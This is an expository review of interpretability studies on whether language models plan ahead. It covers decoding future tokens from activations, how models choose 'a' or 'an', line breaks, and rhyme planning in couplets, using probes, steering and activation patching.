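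The other result comes from training models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply. The ordinary model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit number 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model and hurt the myopic one. Wu and colleagues think the ordinary model uses the padding positions for computation needed later, which myopic training does not reward. How much a model pre-caches therefore depends on the task as well as on the model's size.

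### Reading the next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how far ahead a single activation can predict, which the myopia gap does not measure. They tried to recover the next four tokens from one activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and knew of no earlier work on decoding such distant tokens this way. Distance 1 means the next token, distance 2 the one after it, and so on.

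Pal and colleagues compared four decoders. One linear model predicted the later token directly. Another predicted the final-layer activation at the later position, which GPT-J's last step then turned into token scores. The other two decoders transplanted the activation into the last token of an unrelated prompt and let GPT-J continue. One used handwritten generic prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The other replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to make the continuation match what GPT-J had predicted in the original context.

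The trained prompt was the most accurate method. At distance 2, its accuracy peaked at layer 14, where it recovered GPT-J's token more than 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the linear decoders and about 20% for the handwritten prompts. A bigram model, which uses only counts of how often one token follows another, scored 20.1%. The next token was easiest to read at the last layer, but accuracy for the tokens after it peaked in the middle layers.

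For names of several tokens, Pal and colleagues report accuracies of 44%, 42% and 37% at distances 2, 3 and 4, and describe these as similar to or slightly below those for text in general. As they define the transplant method, the decoder receives the transplanted activation and the tokens that GPT-J originally produced in between. To recover "City" in "New York City", for example, it receives the activation followed by "New York". The 37% at distance 4 is therefore the accuracy of predicting a token from one activation and the three tokens just before it, which is much easier than predicting it from the activation alone. This means the slow decline in accuracy doesn't show how far ahead the activation alone can predict. The bigram baseline covers only distance 2, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy at distances 3 and 4 comes from the activation.

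The choice of text probably raised accuracy too. Pal and colleagues tested 1,000 positions from the Pile, the large text collection GPT-J was trained on, and kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Even within this fairly predictable text, accuracy at distance 2 ranged from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. In one example, the prompt is "Marty McFly from". Partway through the layers, the activation at "from" begins to indicate a film, and by layer 25 the decoder outputs "Back to the Future". A title like this is almost a single unit, so identifying it gives the model several tokens at once.

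*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also claims that ordinary models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. It shows that light additional training lets a model produce several tokens at a time. This is weaker evidence about the original activations, because the training may have taught the model some of the necessary computation.

Ma and Rui ran a stricter test that gave the decoder only one activation. They took 1,200 sequences from the Pile and had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue them, always choosing the most probable token. For every layer and several distances k, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 of the sequences to predict the token k positions ahead, and tested it on the other 200. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At k = 8, it was no better than the unigram baseline, which uses only token frequencies, at any layer of any model.

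A linear probe could not predict the token eight steps ahead from one activation. Randomness cannot explain this failure, because the models generated text without sampling. Running them for eight steps would have produced the right token.

I would not treat eight tokens as a fixed limit, though. The linear decoders in *Future Lens* did only about half as well as the trained prompt, so a better decoder might have predicted further ahead in these models too. Ma and Rui also had only 1,000 sequences to fit each probe's roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion weights, depending on the model. On the other hand, the unigram baseline is so weak that a predictor given the current token, but not the model's activations, could beat it at short distances. The activation might therefore stop adding information beyond the visible text fewer than eight tokens ahead.

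Ma and Rui included this experiment as a control for their work on couplets, where a probe at the newline predicted the rhyme word far better, even though that word was eight tokens away on average. How far ahead one activation can predict therefore appears to depend on the text.

### How the horizon varies with the task

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence by training small models on different tasks. They compressed the activations into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes from before and after the start of generation had in common. They chose this method over probes partly because a probe's score depends on how hard its target is to predict as well as on how much information the activations contain.

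For each text, they collected the activations at every position of the prompt and every layer but the last, which averaged about 135,000 numbers in the grammar task below. They compressed these with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its encoder turned the activations into one vector and replaced it with the nearest of 256 stored vectors, and its decoder tried to reconstruct the original activations from that stored vector. They trained the encoder, decoder and stored vectors together, with no information about later tokens. This gave the entire prompt a single code A between 1 and 256. A second VQ-VAE gave each final-layer activation during generation a code B between 1 and 64.

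They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ], summed over all pairs of codes

The mutual information between the codes is zero if they are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. Because the compression discards so much information, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret only the relative values. They do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

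In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar in which neighbouring tokens strongly constrain each other. The mutual information between the prompt's code and the activation that produces each generated token was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A larger model with over 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline.

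In the other task, the model received a list of connections between numbered nodes, in random order, and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code was more informative about the second than about the first, and on paths with four it remained comparatively informative throughout. The information therefore did not fade steadily in this task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal. Training versions of the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference to the horizon.

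Each graph contained two correct paths, as well as decoy paths that started at node 1 but never reached node 2. For problems that the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much information the prompt's code contained about the correct path the model did not write and about a decoy. With ordinary training, the code contained 7.60 times as much information about the unwritten correct path as about the decoy when the paths were shorter, and 1.45 times as much when they were longer.

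The model could produce this result without having worked out both paths. In these graphs, node 2 is connected only to the last intermediate node of each correct path, so those nodes appear right next to the number 2 in the prompt, and decoys never do. A code that captured only which numbers appear beside the 2 would be more informative about the unused path than about the decoy. It would also be more informative about the second intermediate node than the first, and the gap between the unused path and the decoy would shrink on longer paths, where only one node in four is next to node 2. Comparing the codes with ones made from the prompt's text alone would help separate this explanation from planning. Even real knowledge of both paths could be a breadcrumb, because either path is a correct answer before the first step, and predicting the next token well means giving some probability to both.

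These results also concern the prompt as a whole, so they do not show how much any single activation contains. In an experiment on web text that comes closer to measuring this, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the context into blocks of 16 tokens and found that the most recent block was the most informative about the next token, especially in the last layers. They conclude that most of this information comes from the final position. But the formula in their appendix subtracts the wrong term, so it estimates what the final position adds to the 15 before it instead of what those 15 add to the final one. Their conclusion about the final position depends on this formula, but their finding about the most recent block does not.

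### Exact words and topics

Ma and Rui's probes don't rule out that activations contain information about text more than eight tokens away. An activation can accurately represent the topic of the next hundred tokens and still be little help in predicting any particular one.

Suppose that all an activation h reveals about a distant token is the topic t. The probability of a word w at distance k is then

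P(w | h) = Σₜ P(t | h) · P(w | t), summed over topics

Suppose "tariff" makes up 2% of the tokens in paragraphs about trade and almost none elsewhere, while "the" makes up 6% of the tokens in every paragraph. If h shows with certainty that the coming paragraph is about trade, a probe for the topic would be right every time. But the best guess for the token 20 positions ahead would still be "the", which is right 6% of the time, the same as a guess based on word frequencies alone. Accepting any of the five most probable tokens, as Ma and Rui do in their main results, would hardly help, because the most common words are much the same for every topic.

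Predicting an exact token also requires getting its position right. A model might be almost certain to write "tariff" soon, but one extra adjective would move the word from position 20 to position 21. A probe that predicted "tariff" at position 20 would then be wrong, while a probe for the topic would be unaffected.

Some experiments show this difference between exact and coarse information. On the artificial grammar, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict later tokens from all the prompt's activations. The networks clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, although the compressed codes still shared some information with activations further on. The weak results beyond the next token may partly be a failure of training, because the networks had a very large input to learn from. In mathematical reasoning, *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) reports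 that forecasts from an unmodified model's activations identified the correct next step 70.2% of the time but led to the same next token only 19.1% of the time.

The rapid decline on ordinary text therefore suggests that models compute most of their exact words shortly before writing them, which fits the account in which they keep recomputing their predictions. It doesn't show when they determine the topic. Exact words can also be predictable from further away if something in the text fixes both the word and its position, as a rhyme scheme does for the last word of a line.

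## Articles and other words chosen to suit a later word

A word can constrain the one right before it, just as a rhyme can constrain words many tokens earlier. In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the opening sound of the next word. A model writes the article first, so it needs some information about the next word one step before writing it.

### What the choice of article can reveal

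Articles are convenient to study because there are only two answers to score, and researchers can write a prompt that almost dictates the noun. Take the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". If an indefinite article comes next, the ideal probability of "an" is

P(an) = Σ P(w | context), summed over words w that start with a vowel sound

where P(w | context) is the probability that w follows the article. With made-up figures of 60% for "accountant", 30% for "bookkeeper" and 10% for "auditor", "an" should get 70%. A model could arrive at this figure by representing the likely nouns and checking how they start. But it could also have learned a direct association between financial records and "an", without representing any noun. To show planning, researchers therefore have to find a representation of the noun and show that the article depends on it.

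Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. A model that always wrote "a" would have been right on 77% of them, so the informative cases are the nouns that need "an".

### Features for a noun the model has not written

Each of their prompts contained one completed example and then a description to finish. In a second task, the model completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb must agree with the number after it. The table shows how the results changed with size.

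| Model size | Writes "an" when correct | Writes "is" when correct | Noun features active before "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | rarely | very few |
| 4B | sometimes | just below chance | many when the model succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
| 8B | more often than 4B | always | many when the model succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
| 14B | over 80% of the time | always | many in both cases |

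The small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen gave them the wrong verb, the models still wrote the right number almost every time, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They can work out the number when they have to write it, but one token earlier, when they choose the verb, they apparently either haven't worked it out or don't use it.

To find representations of the noun, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that each imitate one of the model's MLPs. From the MLP's input h, a transcoder computes

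z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)
MLP output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

The vector z has 163,840 entries, and training pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each entry is a feature, which the researchers interpreted from the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes. They calculated how much each active feature increases the other features and the final token scores. In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features increased features that promote "a" or "an", and these raised the score of "an".

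For the causal tests, they automatically selected planning features, defined as features that were active at the prompt's last token, "is", and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in half of their ten most activating texts. For nouns that need "an", setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely on prompts where the model had succeeded, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely on prompts where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect for nouns that take "a", probably because "a" is the model's default. Boosting random features did not help, but setting random features to zero occasionally did some harm.

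The noun features, such as those for "accountant", seem to work mostly through other features that select the article, rather than by directly making "an" more likely at the model's last step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, so that only their direct effect on the output remained. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped.

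Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing "an" would be more like starting to spell the noun than planning for it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found similar results.

The mechanism carries over unevenly to other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. The researchers found few planning features there, and some of these represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender. Chinese uses a measure word between a number and a noun, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing one noun's features with another's produced the other noun's measure word in 20% of cases in the smallest model, rising to about 52% in larger models. This test used only ten sentences.

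### Steering towards a word in prose

The article experiments cover a gap of one word. To test whether models can prepare for a word further ahead, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that promote a specific word before the model writes it. They found such features in a minority of rhyming couplets, and amplified them by a factor of three to seven while the models continued short fragments of children's stories.

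One fragment normally led to "She saw a cat and started to follow it". When the researchers amplified the "night" features, the model wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying "dream" features often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream". The researchers checked whether each continuation contained the target word, made sense, and had changed the preceding words to suit it. Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases.

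The successful changes were also short and highly conventional. "In the" often comes before "night", so the features may promote familiar phrases that end in the word. Hanna and Ameisen tentatively favour this explanation. Promoting such phrases would still prepare for a later word, but perhaps only within a stock phrase. When they amplified the noun features from the article task in the same kind of story, the models often wrote the noun but much less often put "a" or "an" before it. This fits their view that the noun features don't promote the article directly. It also means that representing a noun doesn't by itself make the model prepare the words before it.

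### Changing the answer from inside the question

Maar and colleagues intervened earlier, before the model had begun its answer. They selected ten pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", in which one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a". Steering in both directions gave 20 ordered pairs. For each noun they had 13 questions that strongly suggested it, and the steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two nouns' questions. They added this vector at a single token of a new question, either the last word, the question mark or the newline after it. The last word worked best for most models, but the question mark worked best for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

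Steering made the target noun more common in all 23 models. It also shifted the choice of article towards the one that fits the target noun. For example, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" produced more answers with "a". On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the target noun still appeared far less often than on questions meant to elicit it. These results are for the best combination of token and layer in each model, so steering at an arbitrary location would have a smaller effect.

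Maar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models represent a planned answer at the end of the question. But questions about whales and elephants also differ in content, so the vector may partly change how the model represents the question's content. A model with no planned answer at the end of the question could then still compute the new answer just before the article.

They ran a more informative test on Gemma3 27B. The model answered questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and its answer began "Now there". All the correct answers were 1 or 3. Steering at the question mark could change the verb, the number or both:

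| Correct answer | Model switches to the other verb | Model switches to the other number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

For the question about the keys, steering towards 1 was unusually effective, producing "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. To check whether the number had changed only because the verb had, Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt without steering. The model never answered "1", so in these cases the vector affected the number as well as the verb.

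In the other direction, the model often switched to "are" but never wrote "3". The vector seems to have carried the information that the answer was plural, which would be enough to choose the verb, but not which number it was. The results are therefore compatible with a model that sometimes selects the verb from a representation of the number and sometimes from something less specific.

### Reading the noun before the article

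For an article, the less specific information would be the noun's opening sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for a representation of this sound in three models with one to three billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors that the models look up for each token, using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma, so the models had learned more than each word's first letter. The labels came from the articles that precede each word in Wikipedia, so, strictly speaking, the classifier identifies which article a word takes.

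The classifier provides a direction d that separates the two groups. Kim and Lee made up 500 words by generating random vectors that resemble those of real words, and varied only how far each one points along d. When a made-up word appeared in a Chinese sentence that the model had to translate into English, moving its vector along d changed the model's preference from "a" to "an". The model can't have memorised an article for a word that didn't exist during its training. But the word was already in the prompt, so the model could look it up without predicting anything.

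To test whether the models predict the next word, Kim and Lee used a linear decoder from *Future Lens*. It estimates the final-layer vector at the article from the activation h one token earlier:

F(h) = W · h + b

In late layers, the correct word was among the maps' top five guesses about 90% of the time. The maps were much worse at predicting the word after a randomly chosen token than the word after an article. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 81.8% after articles and 45.1% after random tokens.

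These numbers come from favourable examples, because the researchers kept only passages where the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and, given the article, the next word. In one example, a character "appears in Multiversity as a member of the Justice League", and a reader could probably guess "member" from the words before it. A baseline that used only the text would show how much the activation adds.

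Kim and Lee then tested whether the article depends on the predicted sound. They constrained W to be a rotation or reflection, so its transpose reverses it, and they could convert the sound direction into a direction at the earlier position:

s = Wᵀd / ‖Wᵀd‖

They changed only the activation's component along s, setting it to its average value for the other article. At the best layer, this switched the model's first choice of article in 84–90% of cases. It also switched the choice in 86% of cases in the 70-billion-parameter model, 75% in French ("le" or "la" versus "l'"), and 66% in Italian ("un" versus "uno").

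Kim and Lee conclude that the models predict the next word and use its sound to choose the article. The steering result fits this, but steering may instead have changed the article directly, without changing the predicted noun. Steering worked only in late layers, where the activation also represents the article the model is about to write. The map W was trained on text in which "an" comes before vowel sounds, so it may have learned to infer a vowel sound partly from the model's choice of "an". Changing the activation along s could then change that choice directly. Hanna and Ameisen have better evidence because they changed features that represent the noun and found that little of the effect was direct.

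The small models here often chose "an" correctly, while Qwen3 1.7B never did so in the description task. The results differ partly because Kim and Lee kept only the passages where the model succeeded, and partly because the next word is easier to predict from a familiar phrase than from a description the model has to interpret. How large a model must be to prepare for a noun therefore probably depends on how hard the noun is to work out.

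### Deciding whether a word fits on the line

Models face a similar problem in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, where the length of the next word determines whether a newline comes first. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

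The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must add up token lengths to work out its position in the line. After the second layer, a linear probe could predict the number of characters so far almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Certain attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space remaining. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of the count at the last two tokens with the average representation for a different count, the model's newline prediction changed. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) reports the same curved representation of character counts in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, though it doesn't examine how those models use the next word.

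Near the end of the network, Haiku combines the remaining space on the line with the length of the word it predicts. It should break the line if the word is longer than the space. The activations represent the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A classifier based on this boundary predicted real line breaks with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. In the "aluminum" example, the feature with the most influence on the output promotes a newline when the next word is too long. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

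This arguably meets the definition of planning that Hanna and Ameisen use. The expected word helps cause the newline, the newline makes room for the word, and the word then appears two tokens after "called". But it requires very little foresight, because "aluminum" would have been the next token if the line had been longer. Haiku also seems to base the newline mainly on its most likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that the newline receives the probability of every word too long to fit.

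### When the later word appears

In most of these experiments, researchers found the later word at the last token before the model had to use it. Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features only at the end of the prompt, and Kim and Lee read activations only at the token before the article. Haiku combines the expected word with the remaining space in late layers at the end of the line. These results show that the later word is available in time, but the model may have represented it earlier. For example, "accountant" might already be represented at "records", one token before "is".

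The experiment by Maar and colleagues is the only one of these that intervenes several tokens before the article, and its effect may come from the content of the question. They also report that, in Gemma2 9B, an attention head in layer 39 seems particularly important for question answering, and that most of the activity is in later layers. This suggests that the model retrieves much of the relevant information from the question late in its computation.

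Training gives some reason to expect the model to represent the noun only when this helps predict the next token. At "is", representing "accountant" helps predict "an", so training on the next-token loss encourages it. At "records", representing "accountant" does little to help predict "is", so it would mostly be pre-caching, which Wu and colleagues found to help small models little on ordinary text. The model could still represent the noun early as a breadcrumb, since doing so may be part of understanding a phrase about someone who handles financial records.

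Searching for noun features at every token of the description would show when they first appear. Deleting them only at "records" would test whether the choice of article depends on that early representation. If the deletion changed neither the features at "is" nor the article, the model would probably be working out the noun again from the rest of the description.

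## Rhyming couplets and the end of the first line

A rhyme can constrain a word much further ahead than an article can. The last word of a couplet's second line has to rhyme with the end of the first, and a model that doesn't account for this until it reaches that word may have written a line that no rhyming word can finish. The end of the first line is the obvious place to look for a plan, because the model has processed the sound it has to match but hasn't yet written any of the second line.

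### Candidate words at the newline

Lindsey and colleagues calculated which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had raised the score of "rabbit", the last word of the couplet about the carrot. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. Important parts of the computation took place at the newline, although the researchers had expected improvisation, with features for the subject and the rhyme combining to promote "rabbit". Features at the end of "grab it" activated features for rhymes with "it", which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then increased the activation of features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

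To find which token position mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosted a "green" feature from a different poem, one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the second line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", but both lead naturally to their last word. Other lines fit less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", which Haiku wrote after "There once was a bot named Claude" when "green" was injected.

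The 70% measures how often Haiku can use a word that researchers put at the newline. The only evidence of how often Haiku puts one there itself is the planned-word features found in about half of the poems. Suppressing "rabbit", which led Haiku to write "a powerful habit", is better evidence of normal behaviour than injecting a word, because suppression removes something the model had computed on its own. But that experiment covered only one couplet.

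### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released the model. Training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest open model takes days on an expensive processor. Maar and colleagues therefore used steering, which needs only averages of activations. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night" or with "king". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, and the researchers used 85 to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them.

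To steer from rhyme family A to rhyme family B, they subtracted the mean activation for family A's lines from the mean for family B's lines at one layer and position. They then added 1.5 times this vector to the activation of a test line from family A. The position was either the first line's last word or the newline after it, and they changed the activation only at that token. They tested 20 pairs of families and sampled 50 second lines for each test line, which made 1,000 couplets per pair. For each model and pair, they used the layer and position where steering worked best.

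Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B (before any training to follow instructions), which rhymed poorly even without steering. For the most capable models, a few training lines, or even a single pair, were enough to compute a working vector.

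Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar experiment on Qwen3 models, using transcoder features instead of averages. They multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their original strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Even without steering, the larger model rhymed exactly in only about 60% of couplets, which makes the 40% more impressive. The search also missed some rhyme features. The full set is hard to find because Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant.

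Neither experiment is strong evidence of a plan, because changing the rhyme cue at the end of the first line would also redirect a model that improvises, looking up the rhyme only near the end of the second line. Qwen3 seems to work almost this way. When the 14-billion-parameter model continued "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", features for the approaching end of a line became active partway through the second line, directed attention back to the end of the first, and brought the rhyme features forward. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the line-end features near the start of the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed these features throughout the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed in under 20% of the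 couplets they had previously completed correctly. The text remained fluent, so the suppression had not simply broken the models.

### Whether the line prepares the rhyme

A model that plans its rhyme should choose different words before the rhyme than a model that improvises. Maar and colleagues checked this with their regeneration test, in which the model fills in the last word of the second line without being given the first line. For example, Gemma2 9B had followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", so in the test it is given only "And stood for years, enduring every".

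Some regenerated words will belong to the right rhyme family by chance, so Maar and colleagues used the average frequency of the other rhyme families as a baseline. If, hypothetically, 15% of the regenerated words rhymed with "brick" and the other families averaged 3%, the right rhyme would be 12 percentage points above the baseline. All 23 models scored above their baseline. When the researchers regenerated the last words of steered lines, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one had in unsteered lines. Steering had therefore changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one. In the example, steering towards rhymes with "rain" changed "every trick" to "sun and rain".

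This is better evidence of planning than a change of rhyme alone, but a shared subject could produce some of the same effect. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and so is the line that follows it. A model given only the start of a second line about stars may complete it with "light" because the word fits the subject, even if the earlier words were not chosen to suit the rhyme. Steering does not remove this problem, because a vector averaged from lines that end in words like "rain" and "pain" may still partly represent the subject of those lines, and could change the subject as well as the rhyme.

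Hanna and Ameisen's version of the test keeps the first line and compares two second lines, one that the model wrote normally and one that it wrote while steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each second line and had the model complete it under the same steering. If the steered line was worded to lead to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been easier to produce after it, but the models produced it about equally often after either line. Without steering, the models completed the steered line with the old rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. They completed the normal line with the old rhyme almost every time, but this comparison is unfair because the experiment included only couplets that the models had already rhymed correctly.

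Steering changed the lines. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. But Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the changes helped with the new rhyme. Because the larger models' results leaned towards such an effect, Hanna and Ameisen conclude only that strong backward planning is absent.

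The results of the two tests on Qwen3 can both be correct. The regeneration test removes the first line, so even a short preparation, such as "in the" before "night", can raise the score above chance. In the comparison of the two lines, the steered rhyme features promote the new rhyme whichever line the model receives, so a slight advantage from the words is harder to detect. A model that prepares only the last few words could therefore pass the regeneration test and fail the comparison.

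### Rhyme information that most models don't use

An effect from intervening at the newline is better evidence of planning than an effect at the last word of the first line. The model represents the last word's sound at that word whether or not it plans anything. The newline has no sound, so if an intervention there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved rhyme information to that position.

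Ma and Rui compared the newline with the first token after it in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first used linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from each position. If the information only grew as the rhyme came closer, the later token would predict the word better. In the largest model of each family, the newline was clearly better. In Gemma 3, the largest difference at any layer rose from 11 percentage points in the model with one billion parameters to 38 points in the one with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

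Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into features, to find a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets, this feature tended to be active at the newline after the first line but not after the second. This is hard to explain if a newline carries rhyme information just because it attends to the word before it, since both newlines follow a word with the same sound. Only the first newline comes before a line that still has to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at either newline.

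Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They replaced one token's activations in all layers at once, and the table gives the share of completions that had the new rhyme.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

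Only Gemma-3-27B followed the newline. No other model produced the new rhyme in more than 7% of completions, and some of those may have been accidental. Yet probes could read the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, and at every size of Gemma 3 they read it better there than at the next token. Models therefore often don't use the rhyme information that probes can decode, and having more of it doesn't necessarily change that.

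Qwen3-32B could still use the newline as a backup when it can't get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Replacing only the newline doesn't rule this out, because the last word still represents the old rhyme and later tokens can attend to it. The result shows only that the last word determines the rhyme when the two positions disagree. To test whether the newline serves as a backup, one could block attention from the second line to the last word and check whether the model still rhymes.

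Maar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Gemma3 27B. When they blocked attention to both the last word and the newline, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked attention to only one of them, it still rhymed and did well on the regeneration test, though it got its highest scores on that test only when it could attend to both. Either position is therefore enough for this model to rhyme, although it mostly follows the newline when the two disagree.

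### How the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B

Replacing activations one layer at a time shows when the information moves. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the last word's activation changes the rhyme in early layers, but the effect drops sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, replacing the newline's activation starts to change the rhyme. This effect peaks at layer 33, where 63% of completions have the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have no such crossover. In both models, replacing the last word's activation stays effective across the layers, while replacing the newline's has almost no effect.

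Information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline over the course of the model's layers. Suppose the line ends in "fright" and we replace the model's representation of that word with one for "fear". If we do this in layer 5, attention heads in later layers copy the sound of "fear" to the newline, and the model rhymes with "fear". If we do it in layer 40, the heads have already copied the sound of "fright", so the model still rhymes with "fright". Changing the newline's representation in layer 5 has no lasting effect, because the heads later copy in "fright" from the last word, but changing it in layer 33 works because the copying is mostly finished.

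To find these heads, Ma and Rui measured how strongly the newline attends to the last word in layers 27 to 45. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 put at least 95% of their attention on the last word. Replacing these three heads' outputs had almost no effect, but adding the next two, also in layers 28 and 30, raised the share of new rhymes to 46%. With path patching, which isolates what the heads carry from the last word to the newline, the same five heads raised the share to 57%. This is about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline never produced the new rhyme, so the effect seems to come from attention.

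Including more heads lowered the effect, to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen. Ma and Rui take the peak at five heads as a sign of a compact mechanism. But they chose that number because it worked best on the same five prompt pairs they used to measure the effect, so the match with the full replacement may be partly luck.

The small sample also makes the 63% uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui computed the interval by repeatedly drawing five pairs with replacement from the original five, which allows only 126 possible combinations, so even the interval is rough. The 63% is also the highest result among many layers, and picking the best layer tends to overstate the effect a little. The handoff is better supported than its exact size. Steering with ten rhyme families showed the same crossover, and steering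 at the newline between layers 30 and 40 produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of completions. Replacing the comma just before the newline did almost nothing, so the effect is specific to the newline.

Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the newline has a pronounced effect in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, but not in the other models they tested. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Gemma2 9B can be redirected from the newline and Llama-3.1-70B can't. Ma and Rui suggest that the handoff depends on both scale and architecture, but they don't know which feature of Gemma3 27B or its training produces it.

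### A copied sound or a planned word

A causal effect at the newline still doesn't prove that the model has planned a word there. The five heads could be copying the sound of "fright" to the newline, where the model retrieves it at later tokens, just as Qwen3 retrieves it from the last word. In that case, the model might not have worked out anything about how the second line should end. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the words before it changed to suit it. The prompts in their appendix also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a plan at the newline couldn't have changed those words.

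Maar and colleagues' steering results for Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B add some of the missing evidence. Lines written under newline steering did about as well on the planning measures as lines written under last-word steering, so the newline can affect the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The subject of the line may confound these results too, because the newline vectors also come from averages of whole lines.

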